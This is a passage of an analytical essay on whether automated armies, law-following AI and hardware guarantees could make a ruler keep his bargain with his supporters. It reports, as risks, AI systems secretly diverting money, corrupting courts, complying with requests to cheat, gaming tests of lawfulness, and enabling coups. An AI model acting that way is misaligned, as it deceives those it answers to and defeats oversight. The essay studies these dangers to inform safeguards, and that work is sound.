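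## Whether automated forces could be made to uphold the bargain

Before 1990, few of Kuwait's stateless soldiers could have foreseen that their ruler would soon rely on American forces instead. Supporters who see automation coming are in a better position, because they could demand safeguards for the future while the ruler is still building the machines and still needs them.

In Boix and Svolik's model, a ruler keeps his promise only while his expected loss from rebellion is at least as large as what he would save by breaking the promise. Automation pushes the chance of a successful rebellion towards zero. Supporters could ask him to pay before that happens, or they could keep command of some of the automated forces. They could also ask for machines that follow rules he cannot change alone.

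### Why the deal has to come early

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that rivals must make some deals about advanced AI early or not at all. In its main example, two states each have an even chance of dominating the future. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each state values every tenfold increase equally, the gamble is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would much rather agree to take 5,000 each.

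A ruler and his generals could be in a similar position if neither side knew who would end up controlling the machines. With the same numbers, the most that the generals could get depends on how confident the ruler is:

| Ruler's chance of controlling the machines without a deal | Largest share he would give up for a certain deal |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 75% | 90% |
| 90% | 60% |
| 95% | 37% |
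| 99% | 9% |

These figures assume a ruler who is very afraid of losing. A ruler who valued every unit equally would give up at most half at even odds of winning. But any ruler certain to win would gain nothing from a deal. Davidson and colleagues at Forethought similarly argue that even powerful leaders have reason to support safeguards against coups while nobody knows who will be able to seize power.

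An early deal also has to hold after the ruler succeeds. According to Forethought's essay, sanctions and reputational damage no longer deter a side once it is confident that it could take almost everything. The supporters therefore need a guarantee that will still work when the ruler has that confidence.

### Paying in advance

A ruler who has already paid his supporters saves nothing by refusing to pay them. Advance payment reduces β, the share he still owes, so it could work even if φ were zero. It can take the form of a buyout or of the high early payments in Powell's model, which compensate supporters for the power they are about to lose.

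The payment protects supporters only if the ruler cannot take it back. The businessmen Saudi Arabia detained in 2017 gave up assets they already owned. Supporters would need to move their wealth abroad, or into institutions the ruler depends on, while they could still stop him from interfering. Even then, he could detain them or their relatives until they returned it.

Much of the wealth that supporters would want to share may not exist yet. Suppose the state's revenue is 1 a year today and automation will raise it to 10. At a discount factor of 0.9, a promise of 40% of revenue forever is worth 4 at today's revenue and 40 at the time revenue rises. Assets worth 4 would cover the first amount in full but only a tenth of the second. A third party could hold money for the supporters until the ruler had met certain conditions, but it cannot hold wealth that nobody owns yet, as Forethought notes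 in its essay. The ruler could instead give the supporters shares in the future machines, but he would then have to respect those shares when they became valuable.

Recipients can also lose an advance payment without anyone confiscating it. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they quickly sold their vouchers for very little money, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Generals would probably get better advice than ordinary Russians did, but junior officers and clerks might not.

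The ruler also worries that supporters paid in full in advance could stop working or turn against him. He might therefore pay them in instalments as the machines arrive. This would limit what either side could lose at any one time, but the final instalment would have to come before the machines made the supporters dispensable.

### Dividing command of the machines

Supporters who command some of the machines can still threaten the ruler, so dividing command keeps φ above zero. In the earlier example of partial automation, machines that raised the ruler's share of power from 0.2 to 0.4 left his supporters unable to remove him. If officers kept command of half of those machines, his share would rise only to 0.3, and the supporters would have a 33% chance of removing him. Under the same assumptions (a discount factor of 0.9, a council, and a crisis in one period out of five), he would keep giving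 them up to 80% of the benefits of rule.

Davidson and colleagues suggest two ways of dividing command so that nobody controls enough autonomous weapons for a coup. In the first, each weapon reports to a junior officer, and generals can direct large groups only through their human subordinates. In the second, large groups of weapons act together, but several people must approve their orders, and a court might be able to veto unlawful ones. The researchers also raise a more speculative idea, which is to forbid autonomous weapons to fire on a country's own citizens, leaving human soldiers to deal with any uprising.

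An officer with his own drones could use them against a ruler who stopped his pay. An officer who could only veto orders could stop the ruler from using drones to crush a revolt, but could not use them to force the ruler to pay him. If using any weapon required everyone's approval, the ruler could stop paying his supporters and nobody could respond with force. Supporters with a veto over the army would therefore also need some control over the treasury.

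For automated forces to uphold the bargain, supporters would have to settle who commanded the machines before they entered service. They would also have to settle who chose replacements for commanders who died or retired. If the ruler chose every replacement, he could regain full control by waiting.

He could also dismiss the commanders one at a time, as King Salman did, or buy the support of a few against the others. Davidson and colleagues warn that a head of state could misuse military purchasing to build a personal guard outside the normal command. They recommend controlling machines according to their capabilities rather than their official purpose, because general-purpose robots might also be used to form such a guard.

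A ruler could try to reassure people less formally, by appointing officials known for restraint. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers this as a way for the United States to convince rivals that it would not abuse superior AI. It concludes that such appointments might do little on their own, because outsiders may be unable to tell how committed the officials are. A dictator's supporters would also have to worry that he could dismiss those officials whenever he liked.

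Dividing command of the automated forces would mainly protect the commanders. Thousands of former soldiers and clerks would have no machines to command, so they would depend on the commanders' willingness to risk a fight for them.

### Machines that obey a charter

The legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe argues in *Law-Following AI 3* that AI systems that simply serve their owners weaken promises made before advanced AI arrives about how the parties will behave afterward. A state or company can act only through its agents, so if it cannot show that those agents will carry out an agreement, others will be reluctant to sign.

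In O'Keefe's example, two AI companies consider a deal to share their future profits. One of them builds an AI system to make its shareholders as rich as possible. That system could secretly earn money elsewhere and send it straight to the shareholders, so the other company would never find anything to claim. It could also corrupt the courts that would hear a complaint. The other company can foresee this, so it refuses the deal.

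A ruler's treasury and army could cause the same difficulty. Today he needs officials to stop a pension and perhaps police to silence the pensioner, and some of them might refuse or tell others. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that AI systems loyal only to a government would be less likely to leak, and more willing to take part in a breach because they would have little reason to fear prosecution or losing a career. It cites experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did. Such systems might also break an agreement without orders because doing so would help the ruler. So even a ruler who meant to keep his word would find it hard to prove that he would.

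O'Keefe's remedy is to build AI systems that refuse to break the law. The two companies could agree to use only such systems, tell the systems that the agreement bound them, and let a neutral inspector check them. Any ambiguity in the agreement would be resolved in favour of restraint. Neither company could use AI to gain an advantage in a dispute unless the other had equal access to it. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) makes the general case for designing AI agents to obey human laws. In an article for Lawfare, O'Keefe and coauthors propose that governments use AI agents for high-stakes work only if the agents refuse to violate constitutional and criminal law.

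If the machines refused to carry out a breach, the ruler would gain nothing by ordering one, because in the model he would not save β. This holds only if the treasury's systems go on paying without his approval. If the machines would also remove a ruler who broke the agreement, they would raise φ, even though the supporters had no weapons of their own.

Ordinary law is a poor basis for this guarantee in a dictatorship, because the ruler can usually change it. Even in a democracy, law-abiding officials would have stopped paying India's princes once parliament amended the constitution. Supporters would need a charter that bound the ruler and that he could not amend alone.

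Someone would also have to decide who interprets the charter. Davidson and colleagues warn that if AI systems always deferred to one committee, that committee could use them to stage a coup. Courts do not have this power today because soldiers would probably ignore a court that baselessly claimed the right to govern. Systems that instead followed the intentions of whoever wrote the rules would give those people too much power, and systems that relied only on the text might act on loopholes nobody had noticed. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing the systems on as many strange and disputed cases as possible before anyone relies on them.

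The 2026 essay *Freeing Thucydides* goes further and considers AI systems that would hold the weapons and enforce agreements between rival states. The title refers to the danger of war between a rising power and an established one, the commitment problem that Fearon described. The essay suggests that both sides could accept an AI enforcer that followed fixed rules indefinitely, which they could train together or hold in shared custody. They could accept it without perfect proof that it was reliable, as long as it was a better prospect than war or being hopelessly outgunned within months.

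A ruler and his generals might accept such an enforcer for the same reasons. But the essay concludes that a settlement serves whoever holds power when the parties make it. Generals could win generous terms while they still commanded an army, but they would have nothing to bargain with once machines had replaced them. If the enforcer obeyed the leaders of the major powers rather than their countries, those leaders could take everyone else's property and make the arrangement permanent.

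### If the ruler can retrain the machines

If a ruler can retrain or replace the machines whenever he likes, the charter they follow today does not bind him. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* explains that someone can make a promise more believable by handing the decision to an agent with different aims, but only if others believe the handover is real. Inspectors may not be able to tell whether it is. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out that it is hard to distinguish an AI system that merely behaves lawfully from one that treats the law as binding, and that AI systems often find ways to game tests for the difference.

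The safeguards against retraining do not have to be perfect, however. Suppose a ruler can make one attempt to retrain the machines, and would be free of his promise for good if it succeeded but lose office if it failed. He keeps the promise as long as the share of revenue he owes is no larger than the chance of failure. He would keep a promise of 40% only if the attempt had at least a 40% chance of failing, but a 1% chance would be enough to protect pensions worth 1% of revenue.

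This holds only if the ruler loses something when he fails. If the machines merely refused to accept the change, he could try again. With a 10% chance of success each year, he would have about a 65% chance of succeeding within ten years.

Defenders of these safeguards reply that supporters could insist on them at the start, while the ruler still needs their help. This applies Myerson's argument about recruitment to machines. The supporters could refuse to install any system that one person could alter. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for states, in which AI hardware accepts new rules only if all or a large fraction of the participants approve. Weaker states would keep a say after falling behind, so they would have less reason to use their military strength while they still had it.

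Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but think some would be hard to remove without help. A government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself, and cutting off information about AI systems would harm other powerful people, who might resist. They also expect that many would-be usurpers would seize power if an easy chance arose but would not spend years creating one.

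Their proposals are mainly for democracies. In his interview with AXRP, Davidson sounded much less hopeful about countries such as China and Russia, whose rulers have already concentrated much of the power in their own hands. He suggested encouraging early action by people there who still have some power. Foreign suppliers might refuse to sell to such rulers, or sell only systems that would not help concentrate power, but he feared this would only delay them, because China could develop powerful AI and sell it to other autocracies. He noted that even in the United States, little stops the executive from demanding systems without such restrictions.

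The reply explains how safeguards could be created, but they must also last after the supporters have lost their power. While the supporters can still punish tampering, they don't rely on the charter alone. Afterwards they depend on the machines, or on someone else who shares control of the machines. Davidson expects an automated army to contain hundreds of different AI systems, so a ruler would have more systems to retrain in secret and his former supporters would have more to inspect.

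Davidson and colleagues recommend an emergency off-switch in case autonomous weapons attempt a coup. Such a switch would let supporters disarm a ruler who cheated them, but only if they controlled it, since a ruler who controlled it could disable the machines protecting them.

Machines that nobody could retrain would solve this problem, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that automated forces could uphold an agreement even after both sides had come to regret it. If the charter contained a mistake, or the machines misread it, neither the ruler nor his supporters could correct the error. Making the machines easier to repair would also give a ruler more chances to alter them for himself.

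### When conspirators can trust one another

A guarantee that protects a ruler's supporters could also help someone seize power, because it would reduce the distrust among conspirators that protects everyone else. In the earlier selectorate example, a challenger's offer of $100 was worth only $1 to a defector because the challenger would probably drop him after taking power. If machines guaranteed the payment, the offer would be worth the full $100. A plotter with an automated army could likewise assure his accomplices that he would not discard them after the coup.

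The same technology could make threats more believable. Leskelä thinks promises to cooperate will usually be easier to prove than threats, since people have little reason to help verify a threat against themselves. But simple automatic devices, which cannot represent a complicated contract, are well suited to destruction. A plotter might use one to convince officers that he would punish anyone who stayed loyal to the government.

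Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* says that AI tools for confidential negotiation and monitoring could help a small group plot a coup, but that some versions would probably still do more good than harm, partly because they could help the rest of society organize against such plots. Whether the benefits outweigh the harms depends on who can use the tools. If officers could make secret guarantees while the secret police monitored everyone else, the officers would gain far more than the public.

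Machines that followed existing law would be less useful to conspirators than machines that enforced any private bargain, because the law-following machines should refuse to help seize power illegally. A public charter would also be harder to misuse than a secret one, since outsiders could see whom it protected and object. But a ruler and his generals would have little reason to include anyone else in an agreement between themselves.

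Even a lawful guarantee for supporters could leave citizens worse off. Generals who expect the ruler to abandon them have a reason to stop him from building an army that obeys only him. If he can credibly promise them wealth for life, they may let him build it. They would then be safe but no longer able to protect anyone else. Kuwait's merchants made a similar bargain when they gave up their claim to a say in government in return for a share of the oil money.
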